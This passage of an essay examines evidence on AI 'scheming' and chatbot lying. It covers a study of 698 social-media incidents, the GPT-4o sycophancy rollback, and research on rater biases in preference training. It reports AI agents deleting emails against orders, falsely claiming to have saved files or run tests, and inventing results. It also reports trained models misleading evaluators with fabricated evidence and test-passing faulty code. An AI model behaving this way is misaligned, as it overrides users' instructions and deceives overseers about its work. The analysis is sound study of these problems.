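The abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", which makes them sound like records of scheming. Elsewhere the paper describes them as reports that may not be credible. The screening model had instructions to keep doubtful posts so that few real incidents would be missed.

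The scoring was much stricter. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A post with no transcript was supposed to get 0, and one that showed an ordinary hallucination was supposed to get no more than 1 unless the false statement seemed to serve some goal. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and was more plausibly explained by scheming than by a mundane error. When in doubt, the model had to choose the lower score.

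The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other fairly well (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Opus agreed slightly better with their joint scores (0.77). Opus therefore applied the rule much as the experts did, but the experts saw only the same posts and screenshots, so this agreement doesn't show that the rule can identify scheming.

The programmer's screenshot shows "I ran the test and it passed" next to an empty command record. It can't show whether the model registered that no test had run, because a model that guessed would have produced the same screenshot. The scoring instructions give "pretending to run commands it hasn't run" as an example of covert behaviour, and the screenshot seems to fit, but anyone who calls this pretending is assuming that the model registered that no test had run.

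### What the 698 incidents contain

About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total from 698 to 182.

Many of the incidents involved no false statement. The researchers counted behaviour as "scheming-related" if it was either misaligned or covert, so an agent that openly disobeyed an order could qualify. In one case, an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw kept deleting a user's emails after being told several times to stop. That incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, and the researchers merged those 112 into one.

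Other incidents look more like lies. A coding agent twice told a user that it had saved files when it had not, and the data disappeared. Another system presented invented results for a trading strategy, then admitted doing so "to sound authoritative". Over several months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

In several of these cases, the evidence of a motive is a confession that the user extracted from the chatbot afterwards. This is weak evidence, as it was in the exchange about fake websites. The false statements about saved files and ticket numbers are better documented than the reasons for them.

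*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue begun for a report on AI risks in early 2026, separately scores how far an agent exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. Twenty-five of its 44 incidents involved both. The headline figure of 698 combines the two kinds of behaviour, so it can't be read as a count of lies.

### The fivefold rise

The most widely reported finding was that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More talk about scheming therefore can't explain the whole increase. The share of screened posts that counted as incidents also rose, from about 0.2% to 0.6%, and the two increases multiply to give the total:

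1.7 (more posts) × 2.9 (a larger share that counted) ≈ 4.9.

The larger share could mean that models misbehaved more often. It could also mean that more people were using agents, which act on files and accounts and leave the sort of evidence that scores well, or that users had become better at documenting what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention all three possibilities and note that several widely used agents and agent frameworks, including OpenClaw, came out during the period. A video summarised by Summify attributes the rise mainly to OpenClaw and to how people report on social media.

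The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI. But both of these measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use agents. If the use of agents had grown fivefold and the risk per session had stayed the same, incidents would also have grown fivefold. Only the companies have the usage figures needed to test this.

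The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls the July figure a record. But the paper had found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or about ten a day, as in July. July may still be a record for a calendar month, because those 32 days spanned February and March. But the counts don't show a steady rise. Either the daily rate fell by about half between March and June and then recovered, or the observatory changed how it counts.

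The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then logged the news coverage in its monitor of AI incidents under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary includes the claim that AI systems "lied". A reader who added up the entries in both collections would count some complaints twice, the second time with less of the original uncertainty.

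### Criticisms of the study

In an opinion article for Sify, the journalist Satyen K. Bordoloi objects that the 698 incidents are only about 0.4% of the 183,420 posts, and that people posted them because they were unusual. He concludes that scheming must be extremely rare across all conversations with AI. He is right that the posts are a poor guide to how common scheming is, but they are equally poor evidence that it is rare. The other 99.6% include jokes, posts without a transcript and incidents with too little evidence to reach a score of 5, so they can't be counted as chats in which the AI behaved well.

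Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say they can't estimate how often models scheme because they don't know how many interactions involved no scheming. They also think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, since many users don't post, don't recognise what has happened or can't share confidential work. That is plausible, but it doesn't make their count of 698 any more certain.

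Bordoloi would prefer a random sample of ordinary chats, for example from 100 users. This would remove the bias towards dramatic stories, but if scheming is rare, a sample that small could easily contain no cases of it.

His other main objection is that the word "scheming" implies a human-like intention that the data can't establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) had already criticised research on AI scheming on similar grounds, comparing it to earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this criticism and present real-world data as a partial answer. Their data answers the complaint that laboratory scenarios are artificial, but it does less to address the concerns about anecdotes and human traits, since each incident is still someone's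 account of what a machine did.

The paper concedes much of the point about intention, calling the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred" and saying that the most harmful incidents may be failures of ability. Bordoloi goes further, saying that all 698 cases can be attributed to faulty capabilities, unclear permissions and similar causes, but a screenshot is no better evidence for that claim than for the opposite one.

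One disagreement is about the facts of the incident that scored 8, in which an agent submitted code to a software project and, after a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him. Bordoloi suggests that the agent's owner may have ordered the attack. The paper reports that the owner later published the agent's instructions, which were not explicitly designed to produce such behaviour. That makes Bordoloi's suggestion less likely, but the owner could still have ordered the attack separately.

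### Why few complaints might be correct

An example with invented numbers shows how a count of complaints can mislead even if users judge fairly well. In a million chats, a chatbot makes 20,000 honest errors and 1,000 knowing falsehoods, meaning false statements that it internally represents as false. Users notice 20% of the errors but only 10% of the knowing falsehoods, which are better disguised. They suspect a lie in 15% of the errors and 60% of the knowing falsehoods that they notice, and they complain whenever they suspect one.

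Honest errors: 20,000 × 20% × 15% = 600 complaints

Knowing falsehoods: 1,000 × 10% × 60% = 60 complaints

Of the 660 complaints about lying, only 60, or 9%, are correct. These users are four times as likely to call a knowing falsehood a lie as they are to call an honest error one, but most of their accusations are still wrong because honest errors are much more common and easier to notice. Of the 1,000 knowing falsehoods, 940 lead to no complaint about lying.

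The total can also move for reasons that have little to do with deception:

| Change from the starting point | Complaints about errors | Complaints about knowing falsehoods | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 60 | 660 | – |
| Honest errors halve | 300 | 60 | 360 | −45% |
| Knowing falsehoods double | 600 | 120 | 720 | +9% |
| Users call 30% of the errors they notice lies | 1,200 | 60 | 1,260 | +91% |
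| Users notice only 5% of knowing falsehoods | 600 | 30 | 630 | −5% |

If honest errors halve, complaints about lying fall by 45%, although the chatbot deceives people as often as before. A company could sincerely announce that it had made its chatbot more honest when it had only made it more accurate. If the chatbot deceives people twice as often, complaints rise by only 9%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. Complaints also fall if the chatbot gets better at hiding its falsehoods.

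A widely shared news story about lying chatbots could make people more willing to call an error a lie. Complaints would then nearly double, as in the fourth row, even though the chatbot had not changed.

The result depends heavily on the number of knowing falsehoods. If there were 10,000 instead of 1,000, half of the complaints would be correct. None of the three studies measured any of the rates in this example, so the real share of correct complaints could be much higher or lower than 9%.

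### Thumbs down and the GPT-4o rollback

When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down in a chatbot, the company receives the rating together with the conversation, without anyone having to search for it or classify it. But a thumbs down alone doesn't include a reason. The user may have suspected a lie, found a mistake, disliked the tone or wanted a shorter answer.

This kind of feedback contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a statement from that month, the company said it was changing how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. According to a copy of the statement on OpenAI's community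 forum, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

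OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. It describes training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several changes that may have contributed, but it does not isolate the effect of the ratings by comparing the model with one trained without them. They could plausibly have contributed, because a user who believes a false compliment has no reason to press thumbs down and may well press thumbs up.

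Other signals failed as well. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

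Yet user feedback also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Complaints can therefore help developers find problems even when the same kind of feedback works badly as a reward, because a complaint only has to prompt someone to investigate, while training on a reward changes the model whether or not the user was right.

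The two statements leave some doubt about how new the use of thumbs ratings was. The April statement describes the ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI shapes its models, but the May account says that this update introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way. The blog post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who read the May account as describing the first such reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

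### Accusations typed in the chat

Users also give feedback in words. A company can learn much more from "You lied to me" than from a thumbs down, but someone has to find the remark among millions of conversations and interpret it. In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues published a method for doing this automatically. They checked a sample of chats by hand and found explicit feedback, such as a rephrased request or a remark that the answer was wrong, in up to 30% of them. They then used a language model to extract hundreds of thousands of such reactions from over a million conversations. Models trained on this feedback performed better than the original versions.

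Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi were more cautious in 2025. They found that using what a user said was wrong, and not just the fact that the user was unhappy, improved results on short, simple test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The feedback's usefulness also depended on how well the user had worded the original request, so a complaint may reflect a poorly worded request as much as a poor answer.

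Neither study tested accusations of lying separately. Erdal's conversations suggest why they would be hard to use. A program that looked for accusations would flag the user who asked about fake websites, even though that user had told ChatGPT to play a character that makes things up. It would also miss the user who received invented passages from Pausanias without doing anything to invite them, because that user left without accusing ChatGPT of anything.

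### What OpenAI discloses about its use of feedback

In its May account, OpenAI confirmed that it has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that it considers ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns when deciding whether to release a model. It also said that it had mainly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and that these tests had not directly blocked releases. OpenAI promised to treat both problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when user ratings look good.

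The account does not give the weight of the thumbs signal, explain whether OpenAI sorts negative ratings by reason, or mention accusations typed in the chat. The promise in April to emphasise long-term satisfaction would not necessarily help with false answers, since a user who never discovers a falsehood can stay satisfied for years.

Users of other products know even less about what happens to their complaints. Li and colleagues found people who said that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had not answered their feedback or support emails about Gemini, Claude and Mistral's models. A company can use a complaint without replying to it, so these complaints may still have affected training. But without a reply, a user who writes "you lied to me" cannot know whether the model learned from the accusation or whether anyone checked it first.

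## What raters reward when they compare answers

Unlike users who complain about a lie, paid raters are given instructions on what to judge. The instructions that companies and researchers have published ask raters whether an answer is true, but not whether the chatbot believed what it wrote, meant to deceive or was careless. Experiments show that raters miss many false statements, especially in confident, well-argued answers, so they can reward a falsehood without considering whether it was a lie.

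### What companies ask raters to judge

In its early instructions, OpenAI told raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI defined a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and "doesn't mislead the user". In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the chatbot replies that it's not totally clear. OpenAI counted this as a failure of truthfulness because the reply doesn't correct the false premise. Under this definition, an answer that is false or misleads the user is untruthful regardless of what the model was trying to do.

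OpenAI used these instructions for its final tests, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. When it collected the training data, it had told raters to put helpfulness first. Even in the tests, raters could prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had workers chat with a model and choose the more "helpful and honest" of two replies at each turn. It also told them that "lying isn't helpful". *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*, a set of instructions posted on GitHub by jareddk, uses the same phrase as a reason to check for made-up information and website addresses.

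This wording treats every fabrication as a lie, whatever the model represented as true, so raters had a folk attribution before they read any answers. The wording seems to have had little effect even in easy cases. Anthropic did not expect the raters to check many facts, and the raters often preferred answers with dead links, which one click would have exposed. The researchers called such links one of the simplest "lies" to expose. In Erdal's chat records, the laptop owner needed the page and so found the dead links. A rater doesn't need the page and has less reason to click. According to a footnote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers did not focus on honesty partly because they thought other methods might train it better than human feedback alone.

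Newer guidelines are more detailed, but they don't have raters judge intent either. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters scored each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 and ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect information or an unjustified refusal. More important errors count more. If a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names the right team but the wrong date and city ranks above one that names the wrong team.

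Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page document for people who rate Apple's digital assistant. To count as truthful, an answer must be verifiable. If the user supplies a text, the answer must also rely only on that text, so even a true statement counts as untruthful if it comes from elsewhere. The guidelines mention intent only in the rules on harm, where raters are to disregard it. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges in several languages, 15 annotators chose which of two answers "is more truthful" and explained their choices in writing.

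Under all of these rules, a rater who discovers that the programmer's chatbot never ran the test should mark the answer down by the same amount whether the chatbot lied, guessed or had a tool failure. But in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a rater who thinks the chatbot lied can lower the overall helpfulness score without breaking a rule, because that score covers any quality that the other scores miss. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores determines how strongly the rater prefers one of them.

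The *HelpSteer3-Preference* raters also skipped tasks that required internet access or work with files and software on the model's computer. This was sensible because the models might not have had these abilities, but it also excluded many of the tasks in which a chatbot might falsely claim to have done something.

### Raters with little time, and AI judges

Raters who lack the time or expertise to check an answer have to judge it largely by how it sounds. According to a *Guardian* article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater who worked on Google's Gemini had her time limit cut from 30 to 15 minutes per task, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that Google also began to require contractors to rate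 answers outside their field.

AI models also act as raters. They are faster than people, but they can't see what another model internally represented as true either. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an AI judge scores honesty and truthfulness separately, from 1 to 5. For both scores, it sees only the user's instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, so it has to infer honesty from the wording. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), the truthfulness judge scores only whether the claims are correct, and invented citations belong in its lowest band regardless of how the model came to invent them.

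### Confident answers hide errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much factual errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of fault. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

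Raters may have cared little about factual errors or failed to notice them. A second experiment suggests that they missed many. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously and with uncertainty or authoritatively and persuasively, and crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

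Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed the most in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Many of the cautious answers were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers apparently took an uncertain tone as a sign of error.

Assertive answers also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because a good answer may also seem more assertive. In the test of cautious answers, the researchers told the models to answer as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, which may have made the answers worse in other ways. They also acknowledge that their own error counts are not strictly unbiased.

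Another result suggests that a bad impression can make an answer seem less accurate. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also rated them less factual, even though their facts were no worse. A rater who finds a chatbot shifty might likewise see more errors in its answers, but the study did not test this.

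### Raters and reward models penalise doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also found that raters disliked uncertain language in four datasets used to train an open-source reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When a hedged text competed with a plain one, raters chose the hedged text 9% less often. Phrases expressing certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

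Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model with questions about capital cities and the beginnings of possible answers. In a separate experiment, they showed 25 people similar beginnings and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

| Beginning of the answer | Average reward | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, such as "The answer is" | 4.03 | Nearly 90% |
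| Confident, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 | Nearly 90% |
| Hedged, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 | About 10% |

The reward model scored a plain beginning 5.89 points higher than a hedged one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large corresponds to raters choosing the plain version 99.7% of the time. Their actual preference was far weaker, equivalent to a gap of at most about 0.2. The reward model therefore seems to have turned raters' slight dislike of hedging into a severe penalty. Part of the difference may come from the test, since the model was trained on full texts but here scored fragments that never named a capital.

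Some of the raters may also have rejected hedged texts because their answers were worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to express their certainty, 53% of the answers with confident language were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But the fragments scored by the reward model contained no right or wrong answer, so it was penalising the words themselves. A chatbot trained on its scores could gain reward by deleting an honest "I'm not sure" without becoming more accurate.

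An assistant's overconfidence can hurt users' decisions even after it has stopped being overconfident. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues gave participants an AI assistant. During the first 20 questions, it was confidently wrong five times for one group and needlessly hesitant five times for another. After that, its confidence always matched its accuracy, but the first group made the right decision in only 86% of these later rounds, compared with 98% for the second.

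AI judges seem to penalise hedging too. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models graded answers to job interview questions. All seven gave hedged answers lower average scores than confident ones, with gaps between 0.41 and 1.30 points. In one pair, the hedged answer said that a notation is "mainly" used to describe worst-case efficiency, and the confident version left the word out. Employers may want confident candidates, though, so this is only indirect evidence about how AI judges rate a chatbot's answers.

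### Agreement with a user's mistake

Raters can also reward a falsehood because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data collected by Anthropic and found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, other things being equal. They then compared truthful corrections of common misconceptions with persuasive answers that endorsed the misconceptions.

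The reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher almost half the time. People usually chose the fuller correction over the falsehood, but less often when the misconception was hard to recognise.

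Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that Sharma's team had explicitly instructed a model to deceive people for the human part of the study. This makes the result weaker evidence of what ordinary training produces. But the falsehoods were also unusually close to lies, since the model was following an instruction to create a false belief. Some raters preferred them, though the study doesn't show what raters would have done if they had known about the instruction.

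Clearer guidelines may reduce such biases. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, researchers had a language model sort the reasons that raters gave for their choices. Of these reasons, 90.1% concerned qualities close to those in the guidelines, 5.9% concerned style, and 1.4% concerned matters related to sycophancy. The researchers conclude that telling raters to focus on substance worked.

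That is possible, but the written reasons can't establish it. A rater who believes a false answer because it sounds authoritative will give correctness, not tone, as the reason. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were also looking for factual errors when the assertive tone misled them.

### Training that raised approval without raising accuracy

The studies so far show that raters have biases, but not that a model will learn to exploit them. Wen and colleagues tested whether models do by training them on rewards that resemble human judgments and comparing people's evaluations before and after training.

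In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The other was trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests because they had noticed that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

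For each task, people evaluated answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had been through this training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program. They earned more money for correct judgments, so they had a reason to look for errors.

| Effect of training | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
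|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people approved | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were mistaken | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, but they presented their wrong answers differently. One model learned to defend wrong answers by selecting favourable evidence, inventing evidence and hiding gaps in its reasoning. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to use. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

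An invented quotation in support of a wrong answer looks like a lie, but the evaluators who approved it had not noticed anything wrong, so they had no reason to wonder about the model's motives. Training rewarded these answers because evaluators missed the fabrications, not because they forgave them.

The results also don't show that the model was lying. Nobody told it to mislead people, and Wen and colleagues say the developers didn't intend the effect. They tested a detector, based on a model's internal activity, that had identified deliberately trained misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these answers. The model may not have represented its answers as misleading, or the detector may have learned something specific to the earlier case.

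The time limits probably increased the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. Real raters also work under time pressure, as the Gemini contractor did, but some have more time and can search for evidence. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

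### What newer studies add

Later work confirms that people still take an answer's wording as a sign of its accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved. The model's usual explanations had therefore left out useful information it had about its own uncertainty.

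Models still leave out much of this uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging was a poor guide to accuracy. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A rater who always picked the unhedged answer would therefore avoid some errors but still reward many others.

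Some questions in that study left out information needed to answer them, such as whom or what they referred to. The models attempted to answer 471 times, but they first stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 cases. The other 444 answers resemble the local's guess about the library's closing time. The study measured only how often models hedge, so it doesn't show whether preference training caused this.

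Kaiqu Liang and colleagues connect the habit to training more directly in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They borrow Frankfurt's term and measure indifference to truth with a "bullshit index":

Index = 1 − |correlation between what the model believes and what it claims|

The index measures how weakly a model's claims correlate with its beliefs, which are estimated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. If the model always claims what it believes, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. The index is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, a correlation of −1, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. The index approaches 1 when the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

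Liang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the index. In one setting, a shopping assistant recommends products and may have no information on whether a product has the feature the customer wants. After training, the assistant made positive claims more often, whatever it believed. The researchers also found more paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, as Mary did with John.

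If these results hold for current chatbots, preference training makes a model less honest by making its claims depend less on its beliefs, not necessarily by teaching it to say the opposite of what it believes. A user who called the shopping assistant a liar would then have noticed that it really was less honest but explained it wrongly. This conclusion depends on how well the probabilities capture what the model believes, which is uncertain.

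### When people respond well to doubt

In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave some of their 404 participants answers to medical questions from an invented AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. The experiment did not test whether participants would have preferred the hedged answers in a direct comparison.

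The effect of hedging depends largely on which answers are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to an AI system's wrong answers, and participants accepted 34% of these answers, down from 59%. Their acceptance of correct answers fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers could do this because they knew which answers were wrong. In another version, the system chose where to hedge from its own estimate of uncertainty, and 69% of its hedges were on wrong answers. Acceptance of those answers fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant in this study. Acceptance of correct answers that the system hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. A rater who can't check the facts can't tell a useful hedge from a needless one, so either may make the chatbot lose the comparison.

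Developers can ask raters to favour answers that express appropriate doubt. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters should generally prefer the answer that acknowledges uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. If a model declines to answer because its knowledge is out of date, and explains this correctly, raters should not penalise it.

The GitHub page by jareddk also includes sample conversations meant to teach a model to behave honestly. In one, the assistant describes its memory of a Bangladeshi election as "a bit hazy" and suggests looking it up. In another, it quotes a poem by Yeats and adds that it may have misremembered it. Whether a model keeps such habits will depend partly on whether raters choose these answers over more confident ones.

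### How raters treat an admitted mistake

Admitting an error is harder to evaluate than expressing doubt, because the admission draws attention to an error the rater may have missed. No published study appears to have compared ratings of a chatbot that admits a mistake with ratings of one that silently corrects it or stands by it. Ashktorab and colleagues compared apologies only with each other.

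Anthropic's workers could tell the model what it had got wrong and then choose between two replies. In some of these choices, one reply presumably admitted the mistake and the other defended the original answer, but the paper doesn't report these cases separately.

The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could lead raters to penalize a chatbot for correcting its own earlier mistake. Raters judge only the chatbot's last reply, in the context of the conversation, and should lower its coherence score if it contradicts what came before. A correction has to do this, so a strict rater could lower the coherence score for the same sentence that raises the correctness score. Correctness takes priority when raters choose between two answers, so an honest correction should usually win, but possibly by a smaller margin than it deserves.

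Folk attributions could also affect how raters respond to an admission. In the accountant experiment, an apology worked better than a denial when the fault looked like ignorance, and worse when it looked deliberate. If raters react to chatbots the same way, they may reward "I made a mistake about the date" but read "I did not actually run the test" as a confession and prefer an answer that never mentions the problem. Training would then discourage admissions in the cases where honesty matters most. This is a conjecture from an experiment on people, and raters who follow their guidelines closely might not behave this way.

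### Preferences without accusations

Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to find errors, Wen and colleagues asked whether answers were correct, and Zhou and colleagues asked people whether they would rely on an answer. None of them asked whether the chatbot had lied, so a rater who rejected a false answer could have done so because it was false, because its tone was irritating or because they suspected dishonesty. No published study appears to have measured both which answer raters preferred and whether they thought the rejected one was a lie.

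HERA lists a study from the NIHAI project that may be more relevant. It uses published literature and a questionnaire to examine how companies apply reinforcement learning from human feedback and how this relates to norms of assertion. The paper is still in preparation, and the summary gives no results.

The philosophical side of that question depends on what raters track. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn accept that feedback training might make some chatbots sensitive to how people track their credibility, because people's judgments of credibility shape the model. But they deny that chatbots have anything to lose. The experiments raise a further difficulty, since they suggest that raters often judge how credible an answer looks. After training, the models Wen and colleagues studied looked more credible but were not right more often.

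Existing data could provide a first test of whether raters judge suspected lies more harshly. The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and *PRIMEAPE* explained their choices in writing. Researchers could find the explanations that accuse a model of lying and check whether those raters rejected the answer more strongly than raters who found an equally serious falsehood but didn't call it a lie. They would probably miss some raters who suspected a lie, because the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines tell raters to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". Such a rater might have written only that the response contained incorrect information.

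## Whether attributions of lying skew the reward for honesty

Raters reward answers that look good to them, so a suspicion of lying could distort what a chatbot learns about honesty. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. People infer dishonesty from cues other than what the model represents as true.
2. This inference changes their ratings beyond the effect of the error itself.
3. The reward model learns the change.
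4. Training then alters the cues and leaves the model no more honest.

There is good evidence that people infer dishonesty from outside cues, and good reason to think that reward models learn whatever impressions affect raters' choices. Several experiments suggest that training can improve appearances without improving honesty, though none of them used ratings from people who suspected a lie. The claim that attributions of lying skew the reward for honesty is therefore only a plausible hypothesis, because nobody appears to have tested directly whether raters penalize an error more when they suspect a lie than when they think the same error is innocent.

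### Being wrong is enough to seem deceptive

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which being wrong was enough to make advice seem deceptive. The researchers had 420 students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsider five of their answers with advice from an AI assistant. Some students discussed each question with the assistant, while others saw a single line that gave the supposedly correct answer without reasons. On the first four questions, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others.

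Some students learned the correct answer after each question. Among these students, those who had received wrong advice rated the assistant as more mistaken and more deceptive. This was true even for single-line hints, which contained no argument or change of tone to arouse suspicion. The feedback revealed only that the advice was wrong, so the students inferred the deceptiveness themselves. They may have done so more readily than ordinary users because the consent form had warned them that the study involved some deception.

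Students who discussed the questions but got no feedback also rated the assistant's deceptiveness differently depending on whether it had been right, although their ratings of how mistaken it was did not differ significantly. The researchers had instructed the assistant to defend false answers, and some of these were hard to defend coherently, so the students may have noticed a real sign that something was wrong. Folk attributions can therefore contain some information about what a chatbot is doing, but they gave little protection here. On the last question, the assistant that had always been wrong talked 48% of these students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the one that had been right, a difference that was not statistically significant.

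People also explain a reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people interpreted replies that didn't fit the conversation. About half believed an AI had written the replies, and the rest believed a human had. Participants put the mismatch down to a misunderstanding 455 times for the AI and 177 times for the human. This supports the premise, since a label is no evidence of what the speaker believed. It also suggests that people often see incompetence when a chatbot's reply is odd, as most of Banks's interviewees did when they criticised the holiday chat, so suspicions of lying may be too rare to affect the reward much.

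### The missing test

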